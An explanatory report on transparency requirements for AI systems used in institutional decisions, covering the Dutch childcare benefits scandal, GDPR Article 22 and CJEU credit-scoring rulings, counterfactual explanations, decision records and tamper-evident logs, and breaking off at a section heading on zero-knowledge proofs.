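# Transparency requirements for AI systems that make institutional decisions

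## How AI decides inside institutions, and what can be disclosed

Banks, employers, benefit agencies, research funders and courts use computer systems to make decisions about people, or to shape decisions that an employee then signs. Transparency requirements are rules on what an institution must reveal about such a system, to whom, and when. One rule may require only a sentence in a letter telling an applicant that software was used in the decision, while another requires a government to publish a list of every system it runs or to keep files that a judge can later demand.

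In this report, an automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or shapes so strongly that human involvement adds little. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, the deployer is the institution that uses it to make decisions, and the person affected is the individual or organisation the decision is about. A bank that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

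### One refused loan, from model to letter

Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the bank turns her down. The decision began before she applied, when a software company, the provider, fitted a statistical model to records of past loans (income, debts, payment history, whether the borrower repaid). The model takes a new applicant's details and estimates the chance that she will default. At this stage the provider could disclose which facts the model uses, where the past records came from, how often its estimates turn out wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for some groups than for others. The provider also has reasons not to disclose these things, since the model is its product and applicants who know the details might game it.

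The bank, not the model, sets the level of estimated risk above which it declines applicants. This threshold is a business decision, so a cautious bank may decline people whom a more ambitious bank that bought the same model would accept. Banks usually add their own rules, such as not lending to anyone in bankruptcy. As the deployer, the bank could disclose the threshold, the extra rules and who approved them. It could also disclose any impact assessment, which is a written examination, usually made before use, of whom a system may harm and how. The provider may know none of this, and the bank may not know how the model estimates risk.

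The case then reaches a clerk. Depending on the bank's setup, the clerk sees the score, a red flag, a few codes for the factors that weighed most, or only an instruction to refuse. Some clerks are allowed to override the system but don't have time to do so. Anyone who reviews the case later will want to know what the clerk could see and what the clerk did, so the bank needs a decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, output, human actions and authority behind the decision. Without one, a reviewer may be unable to re-run the case six months later, because the provider may have replaced the model.

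In the final step, the bank writes to the applicant. It can simply say that her application did not meet its lending criteria. It could also tell her that software scored her, name the factors that counted most against her, explain how to contest the result, and state the smallest change in the facts that would have produced a different decision. This last item is a counterfactual explanation, and the next section gives a numerical example. Information is lost at every hand-over, so the applicant receives the least, although she is best placed to notice that the bank has her income or debts wrong.

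### Four kinds of system

The loan model is a scoring model, and institutions use other kinds of system that are hard to account for in other ways.

Some AI systems apply fixed rules that people wrote, such as a formula for calculating a benefit. A patient official can check one case by hand, but a large agency may run thousands of rules, which makes the whole system hard to check. Programmers also translate the rules from a statute into code, and an official who relies on the system cannot tell a mistranslated rule from a correct one.

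A scoring model's weights come from data. A factor is weighted because it correlated with bad outcomes in past cases, which is a weaker justification than a reason the institution would defend to the applicant. A small scoring model can be written out in full on a page, but a large one combines its inputs in too many ways for anyone to follow. Analysts then rely on estimates such as feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. Providers also retrain these models, so a description of last year's version may be wrong about this year's.

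Language models are trained on large bodies of text and produce text in response to a request. An institution might use one to summarise applications, rank candidates or draft a ruling. A language model has no fixed list of factors to inspect, small changes in wording can change its answer, and the same request can produce two different answers. A user who asks for reasons will get fluent ones, but these are also generated text and may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that names the factors that actually produced the result.

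An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can work through several steps, such as checking a register, reading the documents, querying another model, writing a recommendation, and perhaps sending the decision letter. A reviewer may not find a single step at which the decision was made. An error in an early lookup carries through to the end, so a useful record has to cover every step, including what the agent read and what the institution had permitted it to do.

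### Four things that go by the name of transparency

People who call for transparency may be asking for quite different things:

- notice, which tells people that an AI system took part;
- an explanation, which is an account of why a system reached a given result;
- evidence that someone outside the institution can check, such as decision records, test results or access to the system itself;
- public information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, supplier, data and known risks, often in a register, a public list with set fields for each system.

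Notice, explanation, evidence and public information cannot replace one another. An institution chooses the words of its own explanation, so without evidence people have to take it on trust. Public information helps researchers compare systems, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it about her own case. People also need notice that a system is being used, because they won't ask for its reasoning if they don't know it exists.

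Different audiences also need different disclosures. The person affected needs something short and specific, soon enough to correct an error or appeal. The official needs to understand the output before acting on it, so this is the only audience for whom later disclosure is too late. An auditor or a court can handle technical detail, and can often receive trade secrets or personal data under a duty of confidence. The public, which in practice mostly means journalists, researchers, campaigners and members of parliament, cannot receive such material, but it can ask whether the institution should be using the system at all.

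### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known example of an institution disclosing almost none of this to anyone comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later, so parents must return any overpayment. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Parents on low incomes could get back up to 96% of their costs (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021), so they also had the most to repay when something went wrong.

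From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration's benefits office used what it called a risk classification model. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes the model. Fixed rules calculated each family's entitlement. Once a month, before payment, the office ran the draft decisions through the model, which it had trained on thousands of past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% fell below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand and held back the new or increased payment in the meantime, sometimes for months. Accounts of the cut-off differ. The ministry wrote that it depended on how many staff were free, while the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded one statement that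 staff received the top 100 cases and another that they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8.

The model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The office had included nationality partly because a gang had recently committed fraud by claiming benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, though the office's director told the regulator that this alone could not produce a high score. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer predicted anything. The regulator judged the use of the indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

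The employees who checked the selected files knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. According to Amnesty International, parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them, and when they asked what was wrong with their application or which document was missing, the tax authorities often did not answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything a family had received. If the authorities had labelled a parent a fraudster and wanted more than €3,000 back, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

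Data protection law did little to help the families. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. Amnesty interprets this to mean that families with low scores had that right, because the system approved them without human involvement, but families with high scores did not, because an employee had looked at their files. Those employees could not have told the families much either.

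The bodies meant to supervise the tax authorities also struggled to get accurate and complete information. When the regulator first asked, in 2017, the tax administration replied that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that its answers had been wrong or incomplete. The office had kept no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify what the model had used in its first three years. Separately from the model, the office had ordered queries to count applicants by nationality each month. An employee later deleted the queries, citing data protection rules, and the regulator could no longer establish how often anyone had run them. When a member of parliament asked in 2021 for the model to be published, the state secretary answered that nobody could turn an IT application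 into readable documents at the push of a button. She instead sent more than seventy related documents but could not guarantee that the set was complete.

The office also had not examined the system's results as a whole. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that staff had evaluated the system's technical performance and yield, but that nobody properly considered who was being selected until late 2019. People with family incomes under €20,000, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the thousand highest scores. The ministry attributed part of this to low earners receiving the largest benefits, but did not rule out bias. Management adopted the model's data protection impact assessment in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting the model down.

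A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud, and by June 2021 about 42,000 had come forward. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality data, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported. The benefits office also began testing a replacement system on 500 applications for rent benefit. It is designed so that the employee knows why the system selected a case and tells the applicant. A second inquiry produced the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024). Its main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the House's notice, *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud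 Policy and Public Service Provision presents its findings*.

Transparency would probably have shortened the scandal, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented it. Amnesty International argued that openness would have exposed the harm sooner, which is plausible, given that seven years passed before any authority officially established the role of nationality. But a deputy ombudsman had questioned the nationality indicator in 2013, and the government ignored a severe report on the treatment of parents that the National Ombudsman published in 2017. Amnesty itself called the model a small but important part of the affair. Civil servants also singled out nationalities without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. And the benefits law, strictly applied, turned small errors into ruinous debts.

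### Five positions

Proposals for preventing a repeat fall into five broad positions. Advocates of individual reasons believe an institution must give each affected person the specific, true reasons for its decision, and some conclude that it should use only models people can understand. Advocates of record-keeping trust explanations less and want institutions to store enough about each decision for an auditor or a court to reconstruct it. Advocates of public disclosure want registers, impact assessments and sometimes source code made public, so that outsiders can find faults no single applicant would notice. Supporters of the jurisdictional approach treat the issue as one of legal authority and ask whose law applies and which decisions an institution may leave to a machine. Advocates of outcome testing would judge a system by its results over many cases, such as error rates by group, and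 care much less about explaining individual decisions.

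## The case for giving reasons to the person affected

Advocates of individual reasons argue that someone like a refused loan applicant is well placed to spot the bank's mistakes but can do little about them until the bank tells her what counted against her. American credit law and European data protection law both give her a claim to reasons, but they differ on what a reason must contain and on whether it matters that a machine made the decision.

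### What people use reasons for

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the claim on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue those interests within an institution's rules. This includes preparing for future decisions and responding to past ones. Someone who knows that banks count missed payments can set up direct debits well before she needs a mortgage. If she knows that a bank rejected her application because of a missed payment, she can check whether she really missed one and hold the bank responsible if she didn't.

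Vredenburgh thinks people need to know which rules produced a result and why the institution has those rules. A scoring model's weights are based on past correlations, so the model often provides the rule without the justification. If a bank truthfully tells an applicant that her short time at her address counted against her, she knows what happened but can dispute only the statistics.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the lawyers Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to contest significant AI decisions by private firms as well as by governments. They draw on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must give people a fair hearing before it takes something important from them. People need reasons before they can contest a decision, because an applicant who doesn't know the grounds can only complain that the result is bad. Kaminski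 and Urban also insist on procedure. One of their models is the American law on disputed credit-card charges, which sets deadlines for both sides and stops the card issuer from collecting the disputed amount in the meantime. European law gives people a right to contest but leaves most of the procedure to the institution.

Correcting errors is the easiest of these uses to defend, since even a bank that cares only about its profits should want to know that it has the wrong payment history. Planning is harder to defend. Reasons given with a refusal come too late to help with that application, so people who want to plan need the general rules in advance, and more precise rules are easier to game. How much this matters depends on the factor. An applicant who starts paying her bills on time because banks reward it has become a better borrower, but she could also borrow money from a friend to raise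 her bank balance for a day, which would not make her any more likely to repay a loan.

### Refused credit in the United States

Congress has required American lenders to give reasons since 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that turns down an applicant must notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. It also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her.

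The duty to give reasons applies whether or not a decision is automated. A loan officer who acts on a hunch owes the applicant reasons, and so does a bank that uses a neural network to decide.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this rule to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse, and may not use an algorithm for these decisions if it cannot identify the specific reasons for them. In 2023 it addressed the sample form that many lenders copy. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops cannot just tick the closest reason on the form, and even "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Circulars only interpret the law, and the Bureau can easily withdraw them. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The statute and Regulation B both explicitly require specific reasons,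 so they are a safer basis for the duty than any circular.

### Automated decisions in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out the duty in several articles. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions about them, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects.

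Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

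The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's non-binding preamble, but in none of these articles. Lawyers argued for years over whether the regulation gave anyone a right to an explanation, until two cases about credit scores largely settled the question.

#### SCHUFA: who made the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine who had made a decision. Lawyers call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse sided with the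 agency, and OQ went to court.

SCHUFA held the information about how the score was calculated but maintained that the lender had made the decision. The lender generally would not have that information, so on that account the applicant had nobody to ask for an explanation. The CJEU resolved this by treating the score as the decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. They relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, so the score by itself significantly affected the applicant.

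Article 22 therefore prohibits credit agencies from doing this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions applies, even if no one complains. The agency, as well as the bank, must also give the applicant meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

#### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addressed what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy but lost in court in October 2019. It had told CK only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

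After CK won, the agency gave her no further information, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. The second court noticed signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal apparently marked her as unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert advising that court thought the agency should give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

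Under the CJEU's standard, the person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula on its own nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must give this explanation even when the process is complex. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

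The word "actually" helps CK because, if the agency really had produced two conflicting assessments, it had to explain how it reached the unfavourable one, and explaining the flattering one would not be enough. But the court did not give her the expert's means of checking whether the explanation is true. When an organisation believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

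A commentary on the judgment, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), welcomed this as a first step but noted that consumers still cannot obtain the protected information directly. The arrangement is a reasonable compromise if the authority has the staff and the will to examine a scoring model. It is also slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between her first court victory and the European ruling, after which the case went back to Vienna for a decision on what she should receive.

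### What would have changed the result

The judges' suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed and expressed mathematically in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted institutions to be able to explain a decision without disclosing their model, while still helping people understand the decision, contest it and get a better result next time.

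Write x for the applicant's data, f for the model, and y′ for the output she needed. The counterfactual is the set of data x′ that lies closest to x among all those for which f(x′) = y′. To find it, a computer looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises data that miss the desired output, y′, and the second, d, penalises distance from the applicant's real data. The computer raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing the change in each fact by how much that fact typically varies among people, then adding up the results. Without the division, the computer would be comparing euros with years.

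An invented loan model shows how this works. Suppose the bank calculates

z = −1 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.9 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

and converts z into the probability that the applicant will repay, which is 1/(1 + e^−z). It approves loans at a probability of 0.70 or more, which requires a z of about 0.85. The applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her z is −1 + 2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3.

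| Change to her data | z | Probability of repaying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.57 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 1.20 | 0.77 | Approved |
| Income of 51,000 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Approved |
| 7.5 years at her address | 0.85 | 0.70 | Approved |

Each of the last three rows could go into her letter, and each would be useful in a different way. She can check the missed payment. If she was disputing a bill with her phone company that month, she may have grounds to contest the refusal, but if she did miss the payment, she cannot undo it now. The income figure gives her a target, while the row about her address mainly means she has to wait.

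Which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose it divides each change by the amount that factor typically varies among applicants, which is 10,000 for income, one for missed payments, and four years for time at an address. Removing the missed payment is then a change of 1, the extra income a change of 1.1, and the extra years a change of about 1.4, so the letter should mention the missed payment. If income typically varies by 15,000, the extra income is a change of only about 0.7, and the letter should mention income instead. Both letters would be true, so a bank that would rather not draw attention to its payment records could choose a measure that keeps them out of the letter, and applicants would never see that choice.

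American lenders derive reasons from a score differently, and their reasons may differ from those a counterfactual gives. One method in the commentary on Regulation B is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. Suppose those people average an income of 40,000, 0.5 missed payments and three years at their address. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.45 points for missed payments, 0.1 for her time at her address and nothing for income. Her letter would therefore give her payment record and short time at the address as the reasons. It would not mention income, although the counterfactual shows that an extra 11,000 a year would have got her the loan.

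Both methods also leave out the bank's choice of threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, the same model would have approved her as she is. An explanation that describes only changes to the applicant makes the bank's risk tolerance seem fixed, so she may try to raise her income when she would do better to apply to another bank.

Counterfactuals can also reveal discrimination. A lender automatically refused a Finnish man a loan. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The Dutch regulator cites his case in new draft guidance, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). He could hardly use the information to improve his next application, but it gave him strong grounds for a complaint. An institution that looked only for changes an applicant could realistically make would not have found this evidence.

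### The Dutch draft guidance and opaque models

The guidance comes from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which had investigated the childcare benefits office. The regulator held a consultation on it from 21 April to 26 May 2026. According to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a description of a May workshop, the regulator planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

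The Dutch DPA's draft guidelines separate general explanations from specific ones, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). An organisation should give the general explanation unprompted, usually before it decides, for example when someone fills in an application form. This explanation covers the categories of data that the system may use and the overall weight of each factor, which gives people some of what they need for planning. If someone requests a specific explanation, the organisation normally has a month to respond. The specific explanation covers the data that the system used about that person, the weight of each factor in their case, intermediate results such as scores, and how these led to the decision.

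Following an Amsterdam court, the regulator also tells organisations to avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", because these words leave people unsure what happened. PPC Land reproduces the regulator's example of a bad letter, which says that the applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". A better letter would say that the amount she asked to borrow had the greatest effect. An organisation may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system, but it must show a concrete risk and tell the person that it has withheld something. It may not refuse to explain altogether.

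Most of this applies existing law, but the draft goes further on models that are hard to explain. It ranks models by how easily they can be explained. Rule sets, regression models and decision trees are easy to explain when they are small, and the invented loan model belongs in this group. Larger models may need extra techniques, such as counterfactuals or feature attribution. The regulator doubts that any of these yet gives a person a complete enough explanation, and a later section examines whether such explanations are faithful. Opaque models are the hardest to explain, and the regulator knows of no adequate technique for them. An organisation must therefore work out whether it can explain a system's decisions before deploying it. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes from this that organisations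 using large neural networks for such decisions are unlikely to meet their obligations.

The regulator does not accept a language model's own account of why it reached a result as a valid explanation, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters or training. If someone asks for the square root of 9, the model may answer 3 and explain that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model arrived at it. An employer that let a language model reject job applicants with no meaningful human involvement could not meet its duty to explain the rejections by asking the model to write the rejection letters.

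If the final text keeps this position, the right to an explanation will restrict which models institutions may use for fully automated decisions. The American regulator took the same step in its 2022 circular. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, defends such a restriction outright and accepts that it may reduce accuracy somewhat. The restriction follows fairly directly from the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because an organisation that must explain its decisions, however complex its system, cannot lawfully use a system it cannot explain. The standard for an adequate explanation is less certain. The European judges suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, and a computer can search for a counterfactual in almost any model that takes a fixed list of inputs. A bank with a large neural network could therefore argue that it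 meets the court's standard even if it fails the regulator's, and a court would not have to follow the regulator.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Under the article's exception for contracts, a loan applicant can argue that automation was not "necessary" for the contract if an employee could have assessed the loan. The Commission wanted the regulation to state that an organisation may automate such a decision even when a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

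The member states seem to have been doubtful as well. By March 2026 a draft compromise was circulating in the Council, where their governments negotiate, and it no longer appeared to include changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions that the position includes lighter information duties in some low-risk situations, but does not mention automated decisions. The European Parliament must agree its own position before talks with the Council can begin, so Article 22 still stands as the court interpreted it.

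### Decisions that are only partly automated

Critics of the European rules have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22. If an institution has an employee handle the score before the decision letter goes out, the article may no longer apply, and the institution may not have to explain the logic. Amnesty International saw the situation of the Dutch parents with high risk scores this way. Guidelines from European regulators, which Zwenne (2022) quotes in lecture slides, distinguish automated decisions from recommendations that a person reviews and weighs before deciding. Much of what institutions do with AI counts as a recommendation, at least on paper.

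The SCHUFA judgment answers part of this objection. According to a paper of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the judgment covers a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final step. On that reading, some of the Dutch parents had a case, because the benefits office held back their payments before any employee had formed a view, and the delay alone could significantly affect a family on a low income.

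But the judgment does not cover a score that an official considers seriously and sometimes rejects. It also might not cover a bank that builds its own model and has its own clerk sign the refusal. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the judges worried that the applicant would be unable to exercise their rights against either. That problem does not arise when the same bank produces the score and makes the decision. The judges' broad reading of "decision" would still fit the bank, but another court might confine the ruling to its facts.

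Courts and regulators can also look at what the employee does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's claim that its staff had decided to deactivate several drivers' accounts, because the human part had been little more than symbolic. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) describes ways the Dutch regulator has suggested for organisations to test themselves. They can count how often an assessor departs from the algorithm's result, or deliberately feed in misleading data and see whether the assessor notices. The count is only a starting point, since an assessor who never disagrees may be careless or may be working with a very good model. Planted errors are a better test because the organisation already knows the right answer.

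People can request the personal data that an organisation holds about them whether or not Article 22 applies, and in the Dutch regulator's view this includes scores that an algorithm has produced. The loan applicant could therefore learn that the bank had rated her at 0.57 and had recorded one missed payment, even if a clerk made the final decision. She could then correct an error, but she would not know how much the missed payment had mattered. The GDPR also requires organisations to give information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so one could argue that they must sometimes provide it in other cases.

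Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it applies even if an employee signs off on the decision. The person affected can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of output from most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Newer laws in some US states and in Australia also cover decisions in which a human takes part.

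Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* noted that the EU adopted the AI part of its omnibus package on 29 June. That law postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that nobody can rely on it until the high-risk rules take effect.

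The objection therefore succeeds against Article 22 as a complete scheme, but it does much less to weaken the case for a right to reasons. Vredenburgh's argument applies whether software or a clerk refused the loan, and American lenders have given reasons for both kinds of refusal for decades. The European judges justified the narrower rule by the particular risks of automated processing. Those risks support extra safeguards, but they don't justify leaving everybody else without reasons. Under the narrower rule, an applicant who wants an explanation of the logic may first have to show how heavily the clerk relied on the score, and the bank holds that evidence.

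## The case for keeping records that a reviewer can check

A bank can show how heavily a clerk relied on a score only if someone recorded what the clerk did. Advocates of record-keeping think the same is true of most disputes about automated decisions. In their view, an auditor or a court learns more from records an institution made while it was deciding than from an account it wrote after a complaint, when it knows which account would help it and the staff involved may misremember.

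### What reviewers look for

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes its approach from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally examine how an official made a decision, not whether the outcome was right. They check whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, avoided even the appearance of bias, and made the decision personally. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so its courts are used to judging a decision by the process behind it.

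A reviewer can do much of this work without understanding how a model works. To find out whether a bank took an irrelevant factor into account, a reviewer can look at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what the bank entered about the applicant and what the clerk did with the result. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want institutions to keep records on commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. These would include the minutes of the meeting that approved the purchase, the engineers' reasons for using one measure as a stand-in for another, and the definition of fairness the institution tested against. When critics of an American model for predicting reoffending called it biased and its developers called it fair, the two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and the model could not satisfy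 both.

Cobbe and colleagues say records must cover what staff and software actually do, because daily practice drifts from the manual. They also warn against storing everything, since too many logs can hinder a reviewer as much as too few. Some information goes unrecorded because nobody thought it would matter, which they call unwitting opacity. This may explain the documentation missing from the first three years of the Dutch benefits office's model.

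*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) approaches the problem from computer science. A 2016 blog post with the same title summarises the paper's proposal that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for any input. For a bank, one invariant might be that changing an applicant's sex never changes her score. Overseers would choose the invariants, and engineers would design the system so that the bank could show that they hold, even if parts of the system stayed secret.

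### A decision record for the refused loan

The table shows what the bank might store about the applicant from the previous sections if it also used a language model to summarise her documents for the clerk. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Income 40,000 (payslips, uploaded 3 March); one missed payment (credit agency file, fetched 4 March at 10:12); two years at address (application form) |
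| Scoring model | Version 4.2, in use since 15 January |
| Language model | Provider's name and exact version; prompt number 17; settings, including how much randomness the bank allowed |
| Documents retrieved | Payslips and credit file. A letter about a disputed phone bill was in the folder, but the software did not open it |
| Output | Probability of repaying 0.57; text of the summary |
| Threshold and other rules | 0.70, approved by the credit committee on 12 January; no other rule applied |
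| Human action | The clerk saw the score, two reason codes and the summary, kept the file open for 40 seconds and did not override |
| Authority | Lending policy, section 3, which lets clerks decide loans of up to 20,000 |
| Result | Refusal letter sent 4 March, copy attached |

Two of these entries could decide a dispute. The unopened letter suggests the bank refused her over a payment she was contesting, and the 40 seconds suggest the clerk added little to the decision. An accurate explanation of the model would mention neither, because the model processed the data it received as the bank intended.

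The authority field is easy to overlook because software can produce a score without anyone's permission. A reviewer needs the field to check whether the clerk was authorized to refuse the loan and whether the committee had approved the threshold before the bank used it.

### Hash chains

A record is weak evidence if the bank can secretly change it. Suppose the applicant complains, and someone at the bank edits her score from 0.57 to 0.47 to make the refusal look less marginal.

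A hash function makes such an edit visible. It turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In a hash chain, the bank hashes each new record together with the hash of the record before it:

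hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

A toy version, in which each record is just a score as a percentage, shows the effect. Each new hash comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new score and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero, and two other applicants, who scored 81 and 64, follow the refused one.

| Record | Hash in the original chain | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
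| Refused applicant | 57 | 47 |
| Applicant with 81 | 7 × 57 + 81 = 480, so 80 | 7 × 47 + 81 = 410, so 10 |
| Applicant with 64 | 7 × 80 + 64 = 624, so 24 | 7 × 10 + 64 = 134, so 34 |

The edit changes every later hash, so an auditor who wrote down a last hash of 24 in March and calculates 34 in September knows somebody has altered the chain. With two-digit hashes, a cheat could easily adjust another record to bring the last hash back to 24, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

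The auditor needs to have written down the 24. A bank that holds the only copy can edit the record, recalculate the whole chain and present a consistent forgery. The bank therefore has to deposit its latest hash regularly with someone else, such as a regulator, or in a public log.

A variant called a Merkle tree lets an applicant check that her own record is in the log without seeing anyone else's. The bank hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which it publishes. To connect her record to the published hash, the applicant needs one additional hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a million records.

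Neither structure can show that a record was true when the bank entered it, or that the bank entered every decision. If the Dutch benefits office had logged its nationality queries in a hash chain, the chain would have revealed their deletion but would not have restored them.

### Commitments

The applicant may also suspect that the bank chose its threshold after seeing her score. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out without requiring the bank to publish the threshold in advance.

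In January the bank writes its model and threshold into a file, m, adds a long random number, r, and publishes only the hash, c = H(m, r). When a dispute arises, the bank gives m and r to the auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with c. If the two hashes match, the bank must have had this file in January, because it could not have found a different one with the same hash. The random number keeps the file secret until then. Without it, a competitor who already knew the model could hash the file with every plausible threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and see which hash matched c.

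Dun & Bradstreet gave two assessments of the phone customer CK that seemed to contradict each other. A cryptographic commitment could have let the agency prove which scoring rule it had in place when she was refused, but not that it applied this rule to her. An institution can also cheat by publishing several commitments and later revealing only the one that suits it, so the overseer has to require a single commitment for each system and period.

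### Zero-knowledge proofs

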